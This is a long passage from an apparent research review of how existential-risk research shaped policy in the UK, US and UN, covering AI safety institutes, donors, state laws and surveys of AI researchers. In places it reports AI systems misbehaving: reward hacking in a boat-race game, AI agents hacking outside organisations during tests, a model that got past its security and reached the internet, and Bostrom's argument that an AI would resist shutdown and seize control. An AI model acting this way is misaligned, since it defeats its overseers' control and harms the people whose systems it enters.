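The Bill did not become law. A guide to CSER's policy work by Rios Rojas and colleagues describes this project under the heading "Creating a UK Government Bill", which could mislead a British reader, because Bird's was a private member's bill. Government bills have ministers' backing and usually pass, while private member's bills seldom do unless the government gives them time in Parliament. The researchers had changed what a peer proposed to Parliament, which is a real achievement but did not require any minister's agreement.

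### "Future Proof" and later British policy

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, tried to influence ministers more directly. Its report *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther, 2021) made 19 recommendations on biological threats, AI, risk management and research, and asked the government to act within a year. Those with a stated annual cost totalled about £53 million a year, two thirds of it for computing power for AI researchers. The report compared such sums with the roughly £300 billion that Covid-19 cost the UK in 2020.

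The UK government's National Risk Register, for example, had estimated that a new infectious disease other than influenza might kill up to 100 people. As a result, planners concentrated on influenza and had no plan for a lockdown.

Ord and colleagues thought the lack of anyone clearly responsible was a bigger problem than the lack of coordination. Their main remedy was to copy the "three lines of defence" that large companies use. Units of two to six civil servants would manage extreme risks inside each relevant department. A central office under a Chief Risk Officer would check their plans and hold ministers to account, and an independent institute would look for mistakes in the whole system.

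The UK government later published a Resilience Framework in December 2022 and a new Biological Security Strategy in June 2023. These and other official decisions allow a rough comparison.

| Recommendation in 2021 | Estimated cost | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Make one body responsible for all biological threats | £1 million a year | Gave one minister the lead in 2023, without a new national centre |
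| Create a Biosecurity Leadership Council and a liaison officer | £1 million a year | Promised a council of that name in 2023 |
| Ensure that companies screen all DNA orders for dangerous pathogens | Not given | Issued voluntary guidance in 2024 |
| Adopt the three lines of defence | £8.3 million a year | Created a Head of Resilience, but the framework set up no independent institute |
| Provide free computing for AI safety and socially useful research | £35 million a year | Began funding a national computing resource for AI research in 2023 |
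| Keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons | Not given | Promised in 2022 to keep human political control, but did not rule out AI |
| Lower the Treasury's discount rate | Not given | Kept the main rate at 3.5 per cent in its 2022 guidance |

The discount rate, which officials use to compare future benefits with present costs, is the least familiar item but could have had the widest effect. At 3.5 per cent a year, a benefit worth £100 in 30 years counts as about £36 today, so measures against rare disasters look like poor value. A lower rate would have affected decisions across the government, including many unrelated to catastrophes, which may be why the Treasury was slow to change it.

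A match in the table doesn't show that the report caused the policy. *Future Proof* notes that the government had already promised a national resilience strategy, a review of its biological security strategy and an external review of its risk assessment, so some of the later changes would probably have happened anyway. The Biosecurity Leadership Council is the most suggestive match because it has the same name as the body the report proposed. But the report based that proposal on the existing Synthetic Biology Leadership Council, which civil servants also knew about.

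The government accepted a coordinating official and a council, but not a permanent outside critic with an endowment that ministers couldn't cut. It issued guidance on DNA screening before it made screening compulsory. In both cases it chose the option that left itself or companies more freedom.

### How researchers got access

The guide by Rios Rojas and colleagues, published a month after *Future Proof*, explains how researchers became involved in these conversations. It describes six projects: written evidence on AI for the House of Lords, Bird's Bill, the parliamentary group, advice to the Cabinet Office, help for international organisations with foresight (planning for possible futures), and a workshop for the Biological Weapons Convention.

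The guide draws on a survey of nine CSER researchers, interviews with six, and a two-hour discussion with 26. The only other interviews were half an hour each with one policymaker and one broker who connects academics with officials, both of whom the guide describes as affiliated to CSER. It calls all six projects successful and includes none that used the same methods and failed, so it is a useful account of what CSER staff did but can't show which methods work.

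The researchers submitted their evidence to the House of Lords in response to an open call. They wrote it in a shared online document, kept it short, and used a diagram to show how the topics were connected. A call for evidence gets officials' attention, at least long enough for them to read a few pages, but researchers compete with everyone else who replies.

Researchers who wanted to advise the Cabinet Office could wait for an invitation, submit a proposal or use their contacts. The guide recommends intermediaries such as Alpenglow (later the Centre for Long-Term Resilience), which made introductions, trained academics and sent out a newsletter of opportunities to advise the government. *Future Proof* had three lead authors. Two had worked in government departments, and all three held university research posts or affiliations, so they could speak to officials in familiar terms and still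 claim academic expertise. However, the same small network supplied the research, the introductions and some of the evidence that the introductions had worked.

Researchers also made their proposals easy for politicians to agree to. For both the group and the Bill, they first wrote a short paper so that an MP had something specific to support. Parliament already had a standard form for registering groups, and its staff helped to draft bills. For the Biological Weapons Convention, the researchers found a weakness in the negotiations and asked someone who knew the process what was achievable. They then held a workshop where each participant spoke for five minutes, and wrote versions of the report for different readers.

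Most of the projects depended on repeated contact. CSER kept a database of parliamentarians and their interests, and approached them through events, unsolicited emails and MPs' meetings with constituents. It advised colleagues to concentrate on a few MPs at first. The foresight work began with small tasks, which could lead to larger ones if they went well. Researchers coached the organisation through its first use of the new method and offered its staff co-authorship of a paper, which gave them a personal reason to continue.

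The shrewder advice is that researchers should show politicians that a proposal won't lose them votes, and that anyone who asks for more money for one thing could suggest spending less on another. *Future Proof* largely did not follow the second suggestion. It correctly described the cost of its proposals as insignificant in a national budget, but a department would still have had to find the money.

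The guide acknowledges that officials sometimes never use the advice, that credit is hard to establish, and that applications for academic jobs generally have no section for policy work. It also recommends adding a "latest status/final outcome" column to CSER's project spreadsheet, which suggests that CSER had kept better records of its contacts with officials than of what the officials did afterwards.

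### The American Act

American legislators went further than British ones by passing a law on the subject. Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, and Congress passed it in December 2022 as part of the annual defence authorisation bill. Because the Act was part of a bill that Congress passes every year, it did not need a majority of its own, and the vote is weak evidence of how many members cared about it.

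The Act's examples of catastrophic threats are almost the same as the usual subjects of existential-risk research, except that it lists "emerging technologies" instead of AI. Sundaram and Mani say that the criteria for choosing these hazards remain unclear. The similarity suggests that the field's way of grouping dangers had reached Congress, but it doesn't show how.

The first report under the Act was due within a year, but RAND published the assessment by Willis and colleagues in October 2024, nearly two years after the Act passed. It covered six hazards, including one emerging technology, AI. Willis and colleagues judged that global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably keep increasing over the next decade. They recommended more research and planning, including planning for uncertainties that research may never settle.

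The Act also required the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to add a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe to the government's emergency plans within 180 days of the report. FEMA then had a year to test the strategy in an exercise. Counted from RAND's publication, the strategy was due in spring 2025 and the exercise by spring 2026. These steps matter more than the assessment, because an exercise can show that nobody knows who would distribute food if harvests failed worldwide.

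In March 2025, before the strategy was due, President Trump signed an order that gave state and local governments more responsibility for preparedness. This may suit hurricanes and floods, when neighbouring states can send help, but it suits global catastrophes much less well, because every state would need help at the same time and none could negotiate for food or vaccines abroad as easily as the federal government. The order left the Act in force but moved attention away from the federal planning that the Act was meant to improve.

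### The United Nations

In September 2021 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, published *Our Common Agenda*, a plan for reforming international cooperation. It discussed threats to humanity's survival and proposed institutions to deal with them, including an "Emergency Platform" through which the UN would bring governments and other organisations together in a major global crisis. Guterres also proposed a Special Envoy for Future Generations, and suggested a new role on behalf of future people for the Trusteeship Council, a UN body with no territories left to supervise.

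After three years of negotiation, governments adopted the *Pact for the Future* in September 2024, with a Declaration on Future Generations attached. The Pact's opening still uses the field's vocabulary, referring to "rising catastrophic and existential risks". The idea that governments owe something to future generations also remained, and the declaration is devoted to it.

Governments gave less support to the proposed institutions. Guterres had asked for standing authority to convene the Emergency Platform automatically. The Pact asks him only to consider ways to improve the UN's response to global shocks, within his existing authority and in consultation with governments. The Declaration takes note of the proposal for an envoy but does not create or fund the post. Governments did not agree to give the Trusteeship Council the proposed new role. Neither the Pact nor the Declaration is a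 binding treaty.

Existential-risk researchers had several connections to this process, though it is hard to say how much they mattered. According to his biography in *Future Proof*, Ord had advised the United Nations. CSER and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance worked with the UN's disaster-risk office on the briefing note for which Sundaram and Mani wrote their review. But the note came out in 2023, after *Our Common Agenda*, so it can't have inspired the original proposals. The pandemic and climate change also gave Guterres reasons to think about global catastrophes, and diplomats had discussed obligations to future generations for decades in connection with the environment.

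### Why adopted texts lacked money and powers

Jones and colleagues explain part of the pattern with a familiar economic argument. A country that pays to prevent a global catastrophe bears the whole cost but receives only a small share of the benefit, and many of the people who benefit have not been born. A government therefore gains more from endorsing prevention than from paying for it. A minister can declare support for future generations at almost no cost, but a new office needs staff every year and may criticise the minister who funds it.

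Their dilemma about power is incomplete, though, because it implies that weak institutions will survive. The parliamentary group had almost no power, yet it disappeared for more than a year because one person was unavailable. Finland's committee is also weak, but as a permanent committee of the parliament it does not depend on a donor or on one employee's circumstances. Perhaps a weak institution needs a secure place in government even more than a strong one does, since fewer people notice when it stops working.

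Britain has particular difficulty providing that security, because one Parliament can repeal anything an earlier one passed. Hungary could write its commissioner's duties into constitutional law, although that did not protect the post for long. The British government abolished its Sustainable Development Commission in 2010 without having to repeal a law, because the commission had no independent legal basis. Jones and colleagues suspect it was abolished partly because it had often disagreed with government policy.

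The breadth of the proposals may also have made them easier to agree to without acting on them. Sam came to think that more specific requests might have achieved more. An official can say that almost any reform "improves long-term thinking", but it is easier to check whether a requirement to screen every DNA order is in force. Broad requests also need more follow-up, because someone must keep asking what the promised improvement is. According to the retrospective, a government commitment is not yet a policy change, and changes to how governments work can be very slow.

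International agreements are also hard to enforce, because a government may have to act against itself or a powerful neighbour. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons but has no way to verify that countries comply. In 2022 Russia accused Ukraine and the United States of violating the convention and complained to the Security Council, using a procedure that no country had tried before. The Council rejected Russia's proposed investigation, largely because there was little evidence. But Russia, as a permanent member, could have vetoed an investigation into its own conduct. Countries have accepted this weakness for half a century in a treaty about one well-defined danger, so they are unlikely to accept stronger enforcement in an agreement that covers every extreme risk.

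The Welsh commissioner shows that governments will sometimes create an office with legal backing. The commissioner has a staff and statutory duties, and public bodies must follow the commissioner's recommendations. But Welsh politicians created the post to promote sustainable development, a cause with support from several parties and an established environmental movement. Jones and colleagues found no sign that the office considered global catastrophic risks. Of the six institutions they examined, only the Israeli commission had been set up explicitly with dangers from new technology in mind, and Israel had already let it lapse.

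## AI extinction risk: from books to government bodies

*Future Proof* and the American Act covered advanced AI among other dangers, but governments have since created bodies that deal only with AI. Britain has an institute that tests new AI models, and about thirty governments nominate experts to an international scientific report. There is good evidence for several links in a common account of how this happened, in which a philosopher's book alarmed donors, who funded researchers, who then alarmed ministers. But AI also became far more capable over the same decade, and ministers would have noticed ChatGPT without the book.

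### *Superintelligence* and the first donors

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that an extremely capable machine could have almost any goal, and not necessarily a good one. Whatever the goal, the machine could pursue it better with more resources, and could not pursue it at all if people switched it off. If a machine were much cleverer than its makers and its goal differed slightly from the one they intended, it might therefore take control permanently.

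Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2000, had written about this worry for years before Bostrom's book, and Transformer reports that many prominent researchers credit his work with drawing them into the field. Bostrom added the standing of an Oxford professor and a university press. His book sold more than 250,000 copies, according to *AI*, a submission in which the University of Oxford claims credit for the book's effects. Bill Gates and Elon Musk endorsed the book.

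In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico for academics, company researchers and people worried about AI, and published an open letter calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial. The letter did not mention extinction, so people could sign it without agreeing with Bostrom. Musk then pledged $10 million to the institute. That July the institute granted about $7 million to 37 research teams, with a little over $1 million of the money coming from Open Philanthropy.

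The book's influence on Open Philanthropy is unusually well documented. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who ran the organisation, explained why he had changed his mind about AI and named *Superintelligence* among his reasons. An explanation like this, written by the donor soon after the decision, is better evidence of influence than a citation. The University of Oxford calculates that Open Philanthropy had committed about $115 million to projects on risks from advanced AI by late 2020. But donors could also see that AI was improving. Researchers had made a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, and Google bought DeepMind, a London AI company, months before the book came out. Donors would probably have taken an interest in AI without Bostrom, though perhaps later and with less concern about extinction.

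### Problems that engineers could work on

Most machine-learning researchers had little use for an argument about machines that did not exist. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues gave them something more practical in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described five ways a badly designed system could cause accidents. Their main example was a cleaning robot:

- It might knock over a vase because nobody had told it to care about vases (a negative side effect).
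- If its designers rewarded it for seeing no mess, it might close its eyes (reward hacking).
- It could not ask a person about every object it found, so it had to learn from occasional feedback (scalable oversight).
- It might put a wet mop in an electrical socket to see what happened (unsafe exploration).
- Habits it had learned in an office might be dangerous in a factory (distributional shift).

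Amodei and his co-authors mentioned Bostrom's worries, but they thought researchers could discuss accidents without them and that extreme scenarios tended to make the discussion vague. A student could now study reward hacking and publish at an ordinary conference while still thinking the idea of extinction absurd. The problems were also easy to demonstrate. Later that year OpenAI, then a new non-profit laboratory, showed reward hacking in a program that was supposed to win a boat race but scored more points by going round in circles and hitting the same targets.

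The drawback of this strategy was that interest in safety no longer implied agreement with the original warning. Companies also had commercial reasons to want reliable systems, for example in self-driving cars. The growth of research on these five problems is therefore good evidence that specialists accepted the topic, but weak evidence that they feared extinction.

### Malicious use and GPT-2

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) came out of a workshop held the year before. Its 26 authors, from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere, described how criminals and governments might use AI for hacking, physical attacks and propaganda. They suggested that AI researchers sometimes delay or limit what they publish, as computer security researchers do.

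A year later OpenAI did this with GPT-2, a program that wrote passable English. It cited the danger of misuse and released only a small version in February 2019, followed by larger ones in May and August and the full model in November. By then two graduate students had built a copy. OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics accused the company of using fear for publicity.

Some of the same people were involved in both the report and the release plan. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, was an author of the report, and its lead author, Miles Brundage, had since joined the company. This overlap doesn't establish that the report led to the plan, because both may reflect what these people already believed. OpenAI had also announced in its 2018 charter that it expected to publish less for safety reasons. The danger that concerned it was fake text, which is far less serious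 than extinction. Governments later adopted the idea that a developer should assess a model's dangers before releasing it.

### Britain in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. A week after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but none of them did. In May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind these systems, left Google to speak freely about their dangers.

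On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Yann LeCun, who had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, thought such fears were overblown.

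The statement can have had only a limited effect on British policy, because the government had already begun to act. In April it had promised £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI. On 24 May, six days before the statement, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the same three company heads, and the official account of the meeting listed "existential threats" among the risks discussed. In June Sunak announced a summit on AI safety and appointed Ian Hogarth, an investor who had warned of "God-like AI" in the *Financial Times*, to lead the taskforce. The statement probably made it easier for Sunak to defend a decision he was already moving towards. The company heads' private access to him seems to have mattered more, and they had that access because their products had suddenly become important.

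The effects of AI progress on opinion and policy are hard to separate from those of existential-risk research. Hinton said that recent progress had changed his mind about how soon machines might overtake people, but he still needed an argument for why that would be dangerous, and existential-risk researchers had been developing one for twenty years. Sunak had another motive, which was to give Britain a leading role in AI after it left the European Union.

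The summit took place at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it did not use the word "extinction". Sunak also turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities. This went further than most of the general proposals in *Future Proof*, because the institute had civil-service staff and a budget from the start. But it cannot stop a release, and it relies on companies to let it test their models. In February 2025 a Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute and put more emphasis on crime and national security. Its survival under a new party suggests that its place in government is secure, partly because ministers found other uses for it.

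### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a review of the science, chaired by Bengio. An interim version appeared in May 2024. The first full edition, to which 96 experts contributed, followed in January 2025, and the second in February 2026.

Bengio and a team of researchers write the AI report, and staff at the British institute organise the work. About thirty governments, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominate an expert to a panel that comments on drafts. Other academics, companies and civil-society groups also comment, but the writers decide what to include. Governments have more control over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where their delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The AI report summarises evidence without recommending policies, so a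 government can welcome it without committing to act.

The report describes the disagreement among experts without trying to resolve it. The first edition reported a broad consensus that existing AI systems were not capable enough to cause loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Opinions differed about the next several years. Some experts thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it was likely, and others thought it was a modest risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. An official can see from this that experts disagree, but not how many hold each view or which of them has the better argument.

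Some campaigners think the writers are too cautious. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI company and campaigns for strict limits on the technology, complained that a shorter update in October 2025 completely omitted superintelligence, existential risk and loss of control. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* quotes him as evidence that people who worry about extinction censor themselves in front of officials. It also says CeSIA once removed a page about risks from its website, and declined to sign a joint submission to an international consultation because it named no specific danger. Leahy's complaint fits the update better than the series, since the full edition in January 2025 had a section on loss of control. The caution also has a purpose, because a report that took the campaigners' side would lose some of the governments that nominate its experts.

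A yearly report has more trouble keeping up with AI developments. The second edition described current systems as still unable to escape human control but improving in relevant ways. Five months later, companies began announcing that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers.

### Donors who pay for advisers

In autumn 2023 Politico published several investigations into the people advising governments on AI. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for fellows to work on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. It also reported that RAND, which had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year, had helped to draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Critics objected that a few donors had put their own concerns ahead of problems such as discrimination by algorithms. They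 also suspected that licensing powerful models would protect the leading companies, some of which had ties to the same donors.

Horizon answered that it did not give its fellows a policy agenda, and that their host offices chose them and directed their work. Defenders of the network add that officials hear from industry far more often, for example in the European Commission's meetings on AI. Both answers have some force, but a donor need not give instructions if it pays to train people who already share its outlook. Industry's greater access shows that the donors had strong competition, but it doesn't show that voters knew who was paying a senator's adviser.

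Later events suggest the influence was real but fragile. Biden's order required developers of the largest models to share their safety-test results with the government, an idea the network had promoted, but President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. His administration's outline for AI legislation, published in March 2026, concentrated on children, electricity prices, copyright, censorship and education, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The network's donors have kept spending, and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, Transformer reports.

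### Popular warnings and state laws

Two works took the extinction argument to a wider audience in 2025. *AI 2027*, by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a month-by-month story in which AI companies automate their own research and, in one of its two endings, the machines kill everyone. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, calls for an international ban on building superintelligence. Vice-President JD Vance said in an interview that he had read *AI 2027* and wondered whether China would pause if America did. He took the warning seriously but did not change the policy.

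*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* counts 40 members of Congress who had publicly discussed loss of control over AI or AI with human-level general abilities by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023. It gives the growth rate as doubling every 5.5 months, but going from a handful to 40 in over three years is closer to one doubling a year. Only about three of the 40 were pushing for safety at some personal sacrifice.

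State legislators did more. The Center for AI Safety's political arm co-sponsored a California bill that would have legally required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophe. OpenAI opposed it, Anthropic gave it lukewarm support after amendments, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and a year later signed a milder law that requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage, and the causes it lists include a model evading its developer's control. New York passed a similar law that December.

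This is a strong case of policy uptake, because the organisation that wrote the extinction statement also helped write the first bill, and the final law includes the idea of loss of control. Some of the original concern was lost, however, since the law sets its threshold at 50 casualties rather than human extinction and relies mainly on disclosure. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*, reports that Trump has tried to stop states from making their own AI laws.

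### Congress and the companies in 2026

In January 2026 Amodei, now head of Anthropic, published a 20,000-word warning about the dangers of AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than its alarm. A letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, easily confused by name with the pause letter of 2023, followed in July. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi explains that most of its signatories want AI to advance quickly by historical standards, but without a sudden, much larger acceleration.

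The incidents began that same month, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main ones. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its AI had broken into the company Hugging Face, and Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta and Google later made similar admissions. Most of the break-ins happened during tests of the models' hacking skills. They harmed few people, but they gave politicians real examples of AI systems doing things their developers had not authorised.

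Congress reacted most strongly to a warning from Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic after four months and given up his shares. On 8 September he wrote that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and some current employees publicly agreed. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reports that dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action. The Hugging Face break-in had been public for seven weeks by then, so the incidents alone had not been enough to prompt this reaction. But Coxon's argument was an old one, and members might have ignored it without the incidents. One senior Democrat dismissed it, telling Solender that people who bring such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility.

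Two weeks later Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced bills to ban superintelligence. The book *Superintelligence* and its successors clearly influenced the wording. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026), the bills define the banned technology partly by its ability to destroy or disempower humanity. They would also stop companies from training or modifying any system above a set amount of computing power until a new federal department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. Some breaches could lead to 20 years in prison. Neither bill has left committee.

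At the end of September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a White House accord under which internal and external auditors would assess the safety of AI. The accord is voluntary, and Trump described his approach as "self-policing", AP reports. It is policy in the sense that officials adopted a document, but it does not require any company to change anything.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, though not mainly because of extinction warnings. About 45 local measures on data centres were on ballots that month, and roughly 33 restrictive ones passed. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, attributes this to electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure. When Sanders described voters' concerns to McQue, he listed jobs, privacy, children's mental health and democracy, but in a Senate speech on 2 December he cited leading researchers'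 warnings of extinction, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026). Sanders has criticised billionaires for decades and might have wanted to restrain AI companies anyway, but the research gave him a reason to propose a ban instead of a tax or a privacy law.

As of early December, Democrats had not agreed on a bill. Their proposals included mandatory incident reports, independent evaluation of the most advanced models and a "kill switch". They also disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws. Trump could veto any bill they passed.

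### Whether the companies mean it

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would not begin the main training of its next model until at least January. He also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve its successors. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes the delay as a precaution rather than a response to an incident, whereas OpenAI had delayed training in September after a model got around its security and reached the internet. On the same day as Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's leaders published an essay proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence.

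Sceptics have long suspected that such warnings help the companies. In *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, saanyaojha rejects the usual charge that Amodei is protecting his market position or slowing competitors, because Amodei seems sincere. Transformer makes a subtler complaint, which it calls "safety-washing". Company leaders warn of catastrophe, then say they must build the technology quickly because they are more responsible than their rivals. Leaders could benefit from this argument even if they believe it.

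Companies' actions on binding rules are more informative than their statements. OpenAI's head asked the Senate for a licensing agency in 2023, and the company opposed California's bill the following year. Amodei now wants any federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed, which would be an odd request if his company only wanted to avoid regulation. But Anthropic announced its six-week delay eleven days after a stock-market flotation that raised a record $81 billion, so it could afford to wait. KTVU reports that Amodei also told readers a full pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable". The delay shows that his concern can change a schedule, but it doesn't show how much more he would give up.

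### Public opinion

Americans worried about extinction from AI before the famous warnings of 2023. Monmouth University asked about it in 2015 and again in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. YouGov (2023) asked a similar question that April and has repeated it since. MarketingProfs reported one of the later results.

| Date | Pollster | Very or somewhat worried that AI might end or threaten human existence |
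|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Monmouth | 44% |
| January 2023 | Monmouth | 55% |
| April 2023 | YouGov | 46% |
| November 2023 | YouGov | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | MarketingProfs (YouGov data) | 36% |

The two pollsters asked different questions, so their figures cannot be compared with each other, but each series shows a change. Worry rose before GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement, so none of these can have caused the rise. It then fell over about twenty months, during which Britain held its summit and set up its institute, so public alarm cannot have pushed governments very hard at that stage. YouGov found that worry increased again after March 2025.

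The question is also ambiguous. Someone who thinks extinction would be terrible but almost impossible could reasonably answer "very concerned" or "not concerned at all". People also worry about other possible causes of extinction. In another poll from April 2023, YouGov found at least four that concerned more Americans than AI did.

A better test is whether believing that AI could cause extinction affects what people want from politicians. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain 2026) reports that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent of all those surveyed named AI as one of their two most important issues. Since 25 per cent held the first view without naming AI, only about 2 per cent did both. So roughly one in fourteen of the people who expected extinction named AI, a share hardly higher than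 among everyone else. The survey came before the summer's incidents, and the figures may have changed.

By late September, 64 per cent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, including 54 per cent of Republicans, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). About eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that nearly the same share wanted it to protect workers. The poll therefore can't show that extinction was their main reason for wanting a slowdown. The share of employed Americans worried that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21 per cent in April 2025 to 30 per cent in March 2026 (Quinnipiac, 2026). A politician who wants to restrict AI can now draw on several kinds of public worry, and in Labow's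 poll 39 per cent of adults trusted neither party to handle the subject well.

### Did the warnings speed up AI?

Some critics think the warnings increased the danger by attracting people and money to AI development. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described a similar effect in 2023, though not as a criticism. He wrote that Yudkowsky had probably done more than anyone else to accelerate human-level AI, by interesting many people in it, helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

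The history supports much of this. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, an early investor, through a conference that Yudkowsky's institute ran. Altman recommended *Superintelligence* on his blog in 2015 and founded OpenAI with Musk and others that December, partly to keep Google from controlling the most powerful AI. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In 2021 some OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic because they wanted to take more care, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of both CSER and the Future of Life Institute, led its first funding round.

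Safety research also made the products better. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Amodei and colleagues worked on scalable oversight by training a program on people's choices between pairs of short video clips. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices. OpenAI later used the same approach to turn a language model that only continued text into one that followed instructions, which helped make ChatGPT popular.

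The main reply is that the technology would have been developed anyway. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, while working on translation, and large companies were already competing for experts in neural networks in 2012. If those who worried about extinction had stayed away, people who did not worry might now run the leading laboratories, and they would be less likely to delay a model or invite the British institute to test it. But the reply is weaker on timing, because OpenAI bet on very large language models earlier and more heavily than Google did, and ChatGPT's success pushed Google to speed up its own releases. If the founding of OpenAI brought today's systems forward by one year, Anthropic's delay would offset about six weeks of that, and only if its rivals waited too.

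## Surveys of AI researchers and studies of citations

A politician who hears that AI might kill everyone could reasonably ask whether AI researchers agree. Surveys show what researchers believe, and publication records show what they work on and with whom. In the latest AI Impacts survey, about half of respondents put the chance of human extinction, or something about as bad, at 10 per cent or more, but only a small part of AI research concerns safety of any kind.

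### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys AI researchers it finds through their papers. For its first two surveys it wrote to researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and since 2023 it has drawn on six conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), a peer-reviewed journal article, describes the 2022 and 2023 surveys. AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026.

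Since 2022, the AI Impacts survey has asked AI researchers what probability they put on advances in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2016 it asked only about "extremely bad" outcomes and gave extinction as an example.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or similar | Year when machines have a 50% chance of beating people at every task |
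|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 5% (different question) | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 5% | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% | 2042 |

The 2024 figures come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, then dropped almost a quarter of the replies because it had invited those people by mistake. The mean answer to the main question was 18.3 per cent, well above the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. Across all versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents gave an answer of at least 10 per cent and 26 per cent gave at least 25 per cent. The median matches Toby Ord's estimate for AI in *The Precipice*, which many people regarded as extreme when the book came out.

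Opinion moved much less between 2023 and 2024 than the doubling of the median suggests. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5 to 10 per cent once half of them answer 10 or more. In 2023 between 38 and 51 per cent already did, depending on the question.

In 2023, 68 per cent of the AI researchers surveyed thought good outcomes from very advanced AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of this group still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome, so about a third of all respondents held both views.

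AI researchers tend to worry more about other harms than about extinction. In 2024, 83 per cent thought AI making it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent said this of a powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. This is probably the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had a response rate of 4 per cent. The two findings are compatible, since a person can think a disaster has a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about something that is already happening.

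### How wording changes the answers

AI Impacts gives each respondent one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random. The first is the general version above, the second asks only about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI, and the third asks only about the next hundred years. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written by the survey's leader, Katja Grace, gives the 2023 medians as 5, 10 and 5 per cent respectively.

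The 10 per cent is odd, because losing control of AI is one way in which AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than extinction from AI in general. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual had to contradict himself, but the groups were random samples of the same researchers. Presumably mentioning loss of control brought a specific story to mind and made the disaster seem more likely. A politician who quotes "10 per cent" from 2023 and one who quotes "5 per cent" may be describing the same opinions.

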